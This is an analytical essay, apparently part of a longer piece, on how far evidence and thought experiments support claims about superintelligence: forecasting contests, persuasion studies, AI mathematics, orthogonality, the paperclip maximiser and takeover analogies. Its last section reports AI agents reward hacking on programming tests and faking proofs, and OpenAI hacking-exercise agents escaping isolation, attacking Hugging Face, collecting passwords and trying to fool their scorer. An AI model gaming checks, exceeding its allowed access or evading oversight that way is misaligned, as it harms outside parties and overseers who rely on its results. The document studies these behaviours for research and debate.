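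Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of AI forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a 90% forecast of an event that happens scores only 0.01 Brier points worse than a 100% forecast, so one meeting is little evidence of better judgement.

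The Forecasting Research Institute planned a fresh round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results had appeared by early December.

### Bots against a team of professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a contest that comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. It compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which both sides answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the AI team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

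If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, if the professionals say 80%, the bots say 79% and the event happens, the bots score about −1.26.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
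| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, has the latest figure, which shows a difference between the bots and the professionals too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, the bots were doing about as badly as someone who says 65% when the professionals say 80%. The best individuals are still mostly human, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, down from nine in the spring.

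The results so far are consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform a trained team, and it hasn't. Alexander expects the bots to keep improving, and a rise from −20 to roughly zero looks the same whether it is about to level off or continue. The small gain between spring and summer doesn't settle the question, because it could easily be chance. If the bots won by five or ten points for several seasons, on questions that included enough geopolitics, that would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, while several more years of ties would support it.

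Bots have already won a more open contest, the Metaculus Cup, where they took first, second and fifth place in September 2026. In July, forecasters on the site had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and one tournament of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck.

AI has a much clearer lead in speed and cost. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, he writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. One of Preseen's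 developers turned $35 into nearly $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. Alexander thinks this owed a lot to speed, not just foresight, because an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. The developer agreed that he could not repeat it once the easy profits were gone.

Nearly all of these questions are short-term and have clear answers. Much less is known about how AI performs on other kinds, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, and researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Nobody has had time to test AI on forecasts that run for decades.

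Forecasts about AI are evidence against the idea that the best forecasters are near the limit of accuracy. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000, within the year. AI then solved one. One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year and that AI specialists have done better. So, at least on this subject, the best generalists could have made more accurate forecasts from the evidence available.

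### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into ruining themselves. They can, however, test whether people can be talked out of small prizes in a quiz. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct answers and let them chat online with a persuader, who was either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid a bonus for succeeding. Sometimes the persuader had to argue for a wrong answer, so anyone who gave in lost money. Claude talked people into the wrong answer about 46% of the time, and the human persuaders did so about 35% of the time.

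The model, which is now old, had a real advantage at getting people to act against their own interests. But the stakes were tiny, and a person who knows nothing about a trivia question has little reason to resist persuasion. The human persuaders were also ordinary online workers, whereas the prediction concerns trained people. An experienced salesman or fraudster might have done better than the model.

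*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more so. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

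Those gains suggest that the models had not reached a limit on how persuasive they could be when the experiment began. They don't show where that limit is, or whether it exceeds what a skilled human campaigner can do, because the experiment measured changes in opinion and did not compare the models with trained persuaders. Changing someone's view of a policy is also very different from persuading them to hand over their savings.

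As with forecasting, an AI could have a large effect without being more persuasive than a human in any one conversation. A fraudster who succeeds with one person in a thousand needs a great deal of time to find victims. An equally persuasive AI could talk to a million people at once and deceive a thousand of them. That would be a serious danger, but it would come from the number of people the AI could reach, so it would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about skill.

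### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the best evidence that better-than-human performance is possible in a serious field. In June 2026, top mathematicians still seemed to be ahead of AI. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI model scored six out of ten on First Proof, a set of research problems the models had not seen before.

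By December that picture was out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with fewer than 32 in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year, so the new annual rate was 16 times that.

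Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the idea that AI solved only problems that a lucky counterexample could settle, where a computer's fast search through candidates would help.

Many of the best mathematicians had wanted to solve these problems, some of which had been open for generations. Human ability was probably not close to the limit of what could be proved. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for a few tasks in which AI would far exceed people, so this does not refute them, but mathematics is a whole science and a much bigger exception than a board game.

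Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case, because an AI can try thousands of approaches and have a computer check each proof, without waiting for events in the world. Chess has the same advantage. A diplomat who tries an approach to a peace negotiation gets one answer, perhaps years later, and can't rerun the talks. The count also covers only problems that people had already posed. It doesn't measure the ability to choose which problems are worth posing or to invent a theory that opens up a new subject, which is part of being a great mathematician.

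### How far experiments limit the pace of science

Most sciences depend on experiments or observations that take time. Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. If he is right, a mind like Aaronson's sped-up Einstein might have its ideas a thousand times sooner but then spend most of its time waiting for results.

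How much this matters depends on how researchers spend their time. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project, experiments take up the rest, and AI makes the thinking *s* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. The same calculation applies to a project in which AI speeds up only the thinking. If thinking takes 30% of the project's time and AI does it a thousand times faster, the other 70% takes as long as before, and the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast.

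| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Pinker's point is therefore very strong for a field in the top row, where a machine that thought ten times faster than people would bring nearly all the benefit of one that thought infinitely fast. The point is weak in pure mathematics, where almost all the work is thinking. This may partly explain why AI has advanced so quickly there.

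The formula applies if researchers need the same experiments as before, but a better thinker might need fewer. If AI also halved the experimental work in the 30% case, the project would go about 2.9 times as fast, twice as fast as with speed alone. Better judgement about what to test could therefore speed up the project more than another thousandfold increase in AI speed. Laboratories can also run experiments side by side if they have the money and equipment.

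In the AI Futures Project's post, Alexander makes a related argument about learning from less data. He answers Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The minimum practice needed must therefore be small, he argues, and self-driving cars have progressed slowly because their software learned inefficiently.

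That is a fair answer about driving, though the teenager also has sixteen years of experience of how people and objects move. It works less well for new knowledge. Finding out whether a drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let an AI rapidly scale up its experiments on patients or on economic policy. A more efficient learner could learn more from each trial, but it would still need permission to run one.

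An AI can be a superintelligence despite these delays, just as a chemist can be far better than every rival and still have to wait for reactions to finish. But the delays would make it slower to establish that an AI was better at medicine, because its treatments would have to go through the same trials as everyone else's.

There are early signs of such delays. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. The report concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages such as testing and checking. The survey figures are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list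 of ideas may include more bad ones. But one would expect the backlog to grow if AI sped up thinking without speeding up laboratory work.

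## What definitions and thought experiments can establish about future AI

Forecasting contests and proved theorems are evidence about existing AI systems. No test so far has covered what a superintelligence would want or whether anyone could stop one. People usually support claims about these questions with a definition or a thought experiment, which can establish something, but often less than the claim requires.

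### How an imagined case can teach anything

Aristotle thought that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Galileo asked what would happen to a musket ball tied to a cannonball. If Aristotle was right, the slower musket ball should hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is also heavier than the cannonball, so it should fall faster. It can't do both, so we can tell that Aristotle's account is wrong without doing an experiment. The central question of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) is how people can learn about the real world just by thinking.

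The philosopher John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in the form of a story. Thinking can't produce new facts about nature, so any such facts must come from the premises, whether stated or assumed. On this view, a thought experiment is exactly as good as its premises and logic, and if it goes wrong, someone can find the false premise or bad step responsible.

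The false premise may be one that nobody stated. *On Thought Experiments* (Norton, 2004) describes a long rod cut from a metal plate, leaving a slot that it fits exactly. The rod is then sent towards the slot at enormous speed, moving partly along the slot's length. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in their direction of motion, so the rod should pass through with room to spare. But for an observer riding on the rod, the plate is moving, so the slot shrinks and the rod is too long. Norton writes out the steps and finds that the apparent contradiction depends on a hidden assumption that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. They are parallel as seen from the plate, but tilted relative to each other as seen from the rod, which lets the longer rod through the shorter slot.

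To judge claims about AI, it is enough to accept the weaker half of Norton's view, that an imagined case justifies a conclusion only as far as the written-out argument does. Many philosophers think there is more to thought experiments than Norton allows. James Robert Brown, for example, believes that a few of them give people a direct glimpse of the laws of nature.

### Missing background and adjustable details

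The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes was much more suspicious of imagined cases. A laboratory scientist changes one thing and holds everything else fixed to be sure what caused the result. In 1988, Wilkes argued that thought experiments have to meet the same standard and that philosophers' stories about personal identity don't. One such story describes people who split in two like amoebas. The reader has to guess whether these people can tell when they are about to split, whether they marry, and how a university copes if its students keep doubling. Readers guess differently, and nobody can tell whether a reader's verdict comes from the splitting or from the guesses. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) explains that Wilkes took disagreement among readers as a sign that a case was badly described.

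She also warned that people can picture impossible things. For example, they can picture a solid iron bar floating on water, but iron is more than seven times as dense as water, so a bar that floated couldn't be solid iron.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thought experiment improves as its author supplies the details that matter. This seems right, and it is a milder view than that of Wilkes, who wanted philosophers of personal identity to give up thought experiments altogether. Stories about superintelligence often lack the details that matter. Suppose someone describes an AI that escapes from a laboratory and takes over the world in a week. Whether this is plausible depends on whether other companies have AI systems that are nearly as good, whether the AI needs people to run the power stations, and how long it takes to build a factory. A reader may find the story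 plausible if they imagine one brilliant machine in an otherwise ordinary world, but not if they imagine thousands of rival machines watching one another.

How much background a thought experiment needs depends on what someone wants to prove with it. Simon Beck, who disagrees with Wilkes, thinks even far-fetched cases can refute a theory, though they can't support one. A single possible exception refutes the claim that something must always happen, but showing that something is likely takes much more than a possible case.

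Daniel Dennett called thought experiments "intuition pumps", little stories that make the audience insist the conclusion must be true. In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he suggests testing them by changing each detail in turn to see whether the conclusion survives, and he credits Douglas Hofstadter with this advice to "twiddle all the knobs". Ernest Davis applied this test to Aaronson's thought experiment about a sped-up Einstein by replacing Einstein with a scientist who rejected relativity, which showed that the discoveries depended on talent as well as speed.

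### When a definition does the work of evidence

Some claims about superintelligence follow from its definition, even though they sound like discoveries about AI. For example, someone who knew nothing about computers or safeguards could claim that a superintelligence could defeat any safeguard, on the grounds that otherwise it would not be superintelligent.

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would be much better than the best human hacker at breaking into computers, unless hacking is one of the few exceptions the definition allows. The definition does not imply that a superintelligence could break into every computer, because even the best possible hacker can use only weaknesses that exist.

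Some safeguards have no flaw that a more intelligent attacker could exploit. Suppose Alice encrypts a five-letter word by shifting each letter a random number of places along the alphabet, and never uses those shifts again. An eavesdropper could try all 26⁵, or 11,881,376, combinations of shifts, but the results would include every five-letter string exactly once, HELLO and LATER among them. So even a superintelligence could not learn from the intercepted letters which word Alice sent. It might instead trick Alice into revealing the word, or find the notebook where she wrote down the shifts. Whether either would work depends on facts about Alice and the notebook, which no definition of superintelligence includes.

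Defining a superintelligence as an AI that can defeat any safeguard would make the original claim true by definition. But the usual reasons for expecting superintelligence would no longer apply, since evidence that AI will surpass people at every science is not evidence that it will be able to defeat any safeguard. An argument that uses Bostrom's definition to show that superintelligence is coming, and this stronger one to show that nobody could control it, is invalid because the word changes meaning between the two steps. The stronger definition also makes the claim untestable, because if a safeguard held, defenders of the claim could always reply that the AI was not really a superintelligence.

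Real arguments are rarely this crude, but a single word can have the same effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks one of Yudkowsky's arguments into premises:

- Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet.
- An AI that becomes aware of its surroundings and can find security flaws will be able to reach the internet directly.
- Security systems have human and technical holes that a "sufficiently intelligent" AI could exploit.

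The conclusion is that a sufficiently intelligent AI with bad goals will be able to deceive its operators and escape.

Anyone can check whether the computers are connected and whether their security has holes. But if "sufficiently intelligent" means intelligent enough to exploit the holes, the third premise is true by definition if there are holes, and it doesn't specify how much intelligence exploiting them takes. Predicting what a particular AI could do requires comparing its skills with the security around it, perhaps by hiring people to attack the same system and seeing how far they get.

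Definitions are still useful for testing plans. A plan that relies on a human expert outwitting a superintelligence at computer security conflicts with Bostrom's definition, so its proponents have to explain why security is an exception. A plan that relies on an expert checking the AI's work may be consistent with it, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Few people could find the factors of 8,633 in their heads, but most can check with pencil and paper that 89 × 97 equals 8,633.

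### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a subtler change of subject in the standard argument that AI might cause human extinction. They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

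The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The name comes from the axes of a graph, where any position on one axis can be paired with any position on the other.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The first premise requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The second requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. A chess program has high instrumental intelligence but knows nothing beyond the board, so it is not a threat. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about more than the game and notice that it could also win by bribing its opponent or acquiring more computers.

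People can step back further than this. An adult playing a game with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can work out "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" could never work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the two kinds of reasoning.

The best reply is that the AI could have both thoughts but act only on the first. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals but is compatible with intelligence bringing moral understanding. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher without caring about being good.

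Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes how such a machine would reflect on its goals. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. (Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changed its goal, and offer a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.)

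This reply lets both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense, so the charge of ambiguity fails. But it assumes that the AI has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. This is another argument by definition, and Häggström admits that it has "a bit of circularity to it". The argument shows what a true paperclip maximiser would do, but not whether an AI's goal could stay fixed while it became far more intelligent than people.

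Dung has some evidence on that point from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to collect as much of some reward as it can. Engineers train many systems this way, and they can choose almost any reward. Systems that play video games often find a way to collect points without playing the game properly, for example by moving in circles forever, and they don't stop as they get better at this pointless behavior. Dung concedes that nobody knows whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward.

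*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that paperclip stories are unrealistic because they completely separate intelligence from values. In animals, the paper says, the two develop together because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for animals, but an AI doesn't have to find food or avoid predators, and engineers decide what it learns from. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, but knowing those values is different from having them.

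Some philosophers hope that moral truth would restrain a superintelligence. Häggström lists three claims that would have to be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists accepted or leaned towards the first. About 41% leaned towards a view close to the third, that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it.

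Dung argues that even this last view would not protect anybody, because it is about which statements count as sincere moral judgements. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a philosopher who held this view might be right to say that the AI had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the view would not have prevented the killing.

### Steinhardt's three anchors

Häggström's paperclip maximiser is an idealised machine that always does whatever best serves its goal. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defended using such idealised machines as one of three anchors for predicting future AI.

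A forecaster who uses the first anchor, current machine learning, expects future systems to resemble today's. Steinhardt thinks this is a good start but misses abilities that appear unexpectedly. In 2021, for example, researchers trained small neural networks on mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 training steps, a network got every practice example right and almost every new one wrong, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. By a million steps it got nearly all the new ones right.

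Humans are the second anchor. People do some things well that current AI does badly, and future AI will presumably learn to do many of them. Forecasters can use this comparison to anticipate new abilities, but they may also be tempted to assume that AI will resemble people in other ways.

A forecaster using the third anchor asks what a perfect optimiser would do. Suppose the question is whether a future AI will cheat on a test. A forecaster would count how often current models cheat when using the first anchor, and ask when students cheat when using the second. The third requires working out whether cheating or honest work has the higher expected score. If honest work earns 70 marks, and cheating earns 100 but carries a 20% chance of getting caught and scoring zero, cheating earns 80 marks on average. A perfect optimiser would therefore cheat. If the chance of getting caught is 40%, cheating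 earns only 60 marks on average, so the optimiser would work honestly.

Steinhardt values the third anchor because it often contradicts the other two. Someone who reasons only from current AI and people may miss a problem that neither has yet shown. Steinhardt described his own balance as about 70% data and 30% philosophy, and thought that most machine-learning researchers gave philosophy about 5%.

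Steinhardt also admits that thought experiments, his third anchor, have serious limits. The calculation about cheating leaves out how the AI was trained. Real neural networks often generalise in natural ways and change smoothly during training, and researchers can partly inspect their internal workings. He thinks people who focus on ideal optimisers give these facts too little weight and are too pessimistic as a result. Early thought experiments also imagined a single AI far ahead of every other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a range of abilities. More recent ones rely on "goals" and "objectives", which may not correspond neatly to anything in a real network. He therefore relies on thought experiments to identify large problems, but not to provide the details engineers need to solve them.

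A thought experiment can also start closer to real systems, without assuming an AI that is perfect at anything. Steinhardt asks what would happen if an AI did most of its learning while in use, from the material in front of it, rather than during training. Its behaviour might then depend less on what its trainers had rewarded and more on whatever drives it already had. The change could come suddenly, because this kind of learning is much faster than training.

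Thought experiments that assume perfection need special care, as one of Norton's examples shows. A helicopter rotor pushes down a mass *m* of air each second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. If engineers double the rotor's radius and halve its rate of rotation, it sweeps four times the area and the air moves half as fast. The rotor then pushes down 2*m* of air each second at speed *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*. A motionless rotor gives no lift at any size, yet repeating this change infinitely many times seems to produce an infinitely large rotor that could hold up a helicopter without turning.

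Every rotor in the series turns at least slightly, but the limit of the series is a motionless rotor that is not part of it. Something true of every rotor in the series may therefore be false of the limit, and vice versa. Similarly, something may be true of a perfect optimiser but not of AI systems that keep getting better at optimising without becoming perfect. Applying a conclusion about the perfect optimiser to those systems requires a separate argument.

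### The paperclip maximiser, premise by premise

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known product of Steinhardt's third anchor. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In the usual version, a superintelligence has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth into paperclips, along with everyone on it. Written out as an argument, the story looks like this:

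| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI is a superintelligence. | Stipulated |
| 2 | Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. | Stipulated |
| 3 | Its intelligence does not lead it to give up that goal. | Argued (the orthogonality thesis) |
| 4 | Making paperclips takes matter and energy. | Observed |
| 5 | People would try to stop an AI that was destroying the Earth. | Argued, from how people behave |
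| 6 | So the AI could make more paperclips if it controlled the Earth's resources and the people on it. | Follows from 2, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | So it would try to take control, whatever the cost to people. | Follows from 1, 2, 3 and 6 |
| 8 | It would have enough power to succeed. | Argued, or simply assumed |
| 9 | So it would turn the Earth into paperclips. | Follows from 7 and 8 |

Only one premise has been observed, and nobody disputes it. Step 8 also needs more support than it usually gets, because the high capability assumed in step 1 does not include factories, money or access to machines.

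Someone could accept the whole table and still expect that no such AI will ever exist. To turn the story into a warning about real AI, its defenders have to replace step 2 with a claim about the goals that real systems are likely to have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that arguments of this kind fail at this step. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would therefore seek power, and that they would seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control. The first is much easier to defend than the others. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

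The paperclip maximiser avoids this objection only because step 2 rules out any other values. But some concern for people might not be enough to make an AI safe. Suppose an AI gives human disempowerment a value of −1,000,000 and each paperclip a value of +1. It will disempower humanity to make 1,000,001 paperclips. If each paperclip is instead worth half as much as the one before, their total value stays below 2 however many it makes, and the AI never makes that trade. So an AI with several goals could still be dangerous if the value of one could grow large enough to outweigh the rest. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect it in AI systems that people deploy.

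He accepts that training can go wrong in smaller ways. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he expects more capable systems to understand instructions better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

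That answer is weak evidence, for the reason Dung gives. GPT-4o showed that it could explain why the plan was wrong, but a system can understand this without caring. Tests of how AI systems behave when they can gain by misbehaving are much better evidence than their statements about what they would do.

Dennett's test shows which details of the story matter. If the AI makes stamps instead of paperclips, nothing else changes. If it wants only a thousand paperclips, it has much less reason to take over the Earth, although Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that it might keep using resources to make sure it had made a thousand. Step 8 becomes doubtful if other AI systems have similar abilities and different goals, and is no longer credible if the AI is no more capable than an ordinary person.

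The story of the paperclip maximiser works best as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligence must be kind. If such a machine is possible, the claim is false. But the story can't be used to estimate how likely a real AI is to behave that way.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People often defend step 8 by comparing the world to a game of chess. Yudkowsky and others point out that an amateur facing a world champion can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the champion's moves. An amateur who could predict them all would play as well as the champion. Defenders of the step conclude that people can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would beat them.

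The claim about chess is true, and the Elo rating system puts numbers on it. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics.

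Sceptics commonly object that nobody can say exactly how a superintelligence would win, which doesn't show that people would be safe.

However, chess ratings are calculated from past games, so the prediction that a champion will beat an amateur is based on evidence. No superintelligence has competed against humanity, so anyone who compares the two to a champion and an amateur is assuming a gap in ability that nobody has measured.

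Chess also gives both players equal forces. The best program can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate, and a beginner with a king and queen can learn to beat it in an afternoon. Skill can make up for a smaller disadvantage, and programs have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight. Chess players can play more games to find out how large a handicap skill can overcome, but nobody has measured how much extra intelligence an AI would need to make up for starting without an army, a bank account or a body.

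Chess also has fixed rules, unlike the world outside it. A person losing to a chess program can break the rules and end the game by unplugging the computer. A superintelligence might also find options that no person had considered, including ways to stop people from unplugging it. The absence of fixed rules could therefore help either side, and we can't use the rating formula to determine which.

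Finally, people disagree about what an AI would want, whereas everyone knows a chess player wants to win. One chess player can win only if the other loses, but many goals an AI might have don't require people to lose anything. For example, an AI that needed copper might find it cheaper to buy the metal from a mining company than to fight for the mine.

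## How predictions from thought experiments compare with observed AI behaviour

A chess rating doesn't measure what an AI would want. People made several predictions about that long before any AI could act on its own. Those predictions can now be checked because AI agents, which are systems that use tools and work through many steps unsupervised, can run for days at a time.

### The predictions

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and described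 a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and people are testing it, then stops once it is strong enough to get its way. Popular retellings often added a machine that takes instructions too literally, like a genie.

| Prediction | Early source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will meet its stated objective in ways that defeat the purpose | Wiener, 1960 | Capable systems rarely cheat, even when cheating would pay |
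| AI will seek resources and access as a means to other goals | Omohundro, 2008 | Systems that get stuck make do with the tools they have |
| AI will resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it reaching its goal | Omohundro, 2008 | Systems accept shutdown with their task unfinished |
| AI will behave better when it seems to be under test | Bostrom, 2014 | Systems that recognise a test behave no differently |
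| AI will misread plainly meant instructions | Genie-style stories | Systems can explain what the instructions meant |

None of these predictions included a date or a rate, which makes them easy to confirm. "AI will cheat" comes true if one system cheats once. So it matters how often a behaviour occurs, and whether it occurs for the reason given in the thought experiment.

### Cheating

The prediction that AI systems would cheat has come true, though by 2008 it wasn't pure foresight, because a program had already done so around 1980. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rated its own rules by their usefulness, and one rule it produced earned a high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

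Modern AI agents cheat often enough to spoil tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, built a tool to search its old test records for cheating, and people checked each case it reported. But NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, warns that the counts include only cases the tool detected and do not measure any model's rate of cheating.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the best source for rates of reward hacking. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

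Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted raised the number of agents working alone that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

These agents all ran on one OpenAI model, and results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Cheating also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but when the agents moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

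Agents copied a teammate's cheat in 84 of 84 cases, but copied the identical cheat in only 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A perfect optimiser, Steinhardt's third anchor, would cheat more after learning that a cheat works, but that doesn't explain this difference. Vaid had predicted the spread of cheating from research on how people conform to a group, and the human anchor was a better guide here than the perfect optimiser.

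The old thought experiments also did not predict whistleblowers. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that Google DeepMind set to work on mathematical problems. Fake proofs spread through their shared library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents checked for fakes, warned the others or filed complaints, which is more than the 14% that cheated. But the whistleblowers had no tools to stop the cheating.

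### Seeking access as a means to an end

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. The people who wrote the exercises estimated that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into by the permitted method. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They describe what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

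OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the exercises were scored so that they could fool the scorer. In the process, they collected passwords and took control of outside computers, though the exercises called for neither.

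This is close to what Omohundro described. The agents sought Hugging Face's data only because it might help them pass. But they were far from ideal optimisers. They expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for using a forbidden method, and they put much of their effort into defeating that check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out.

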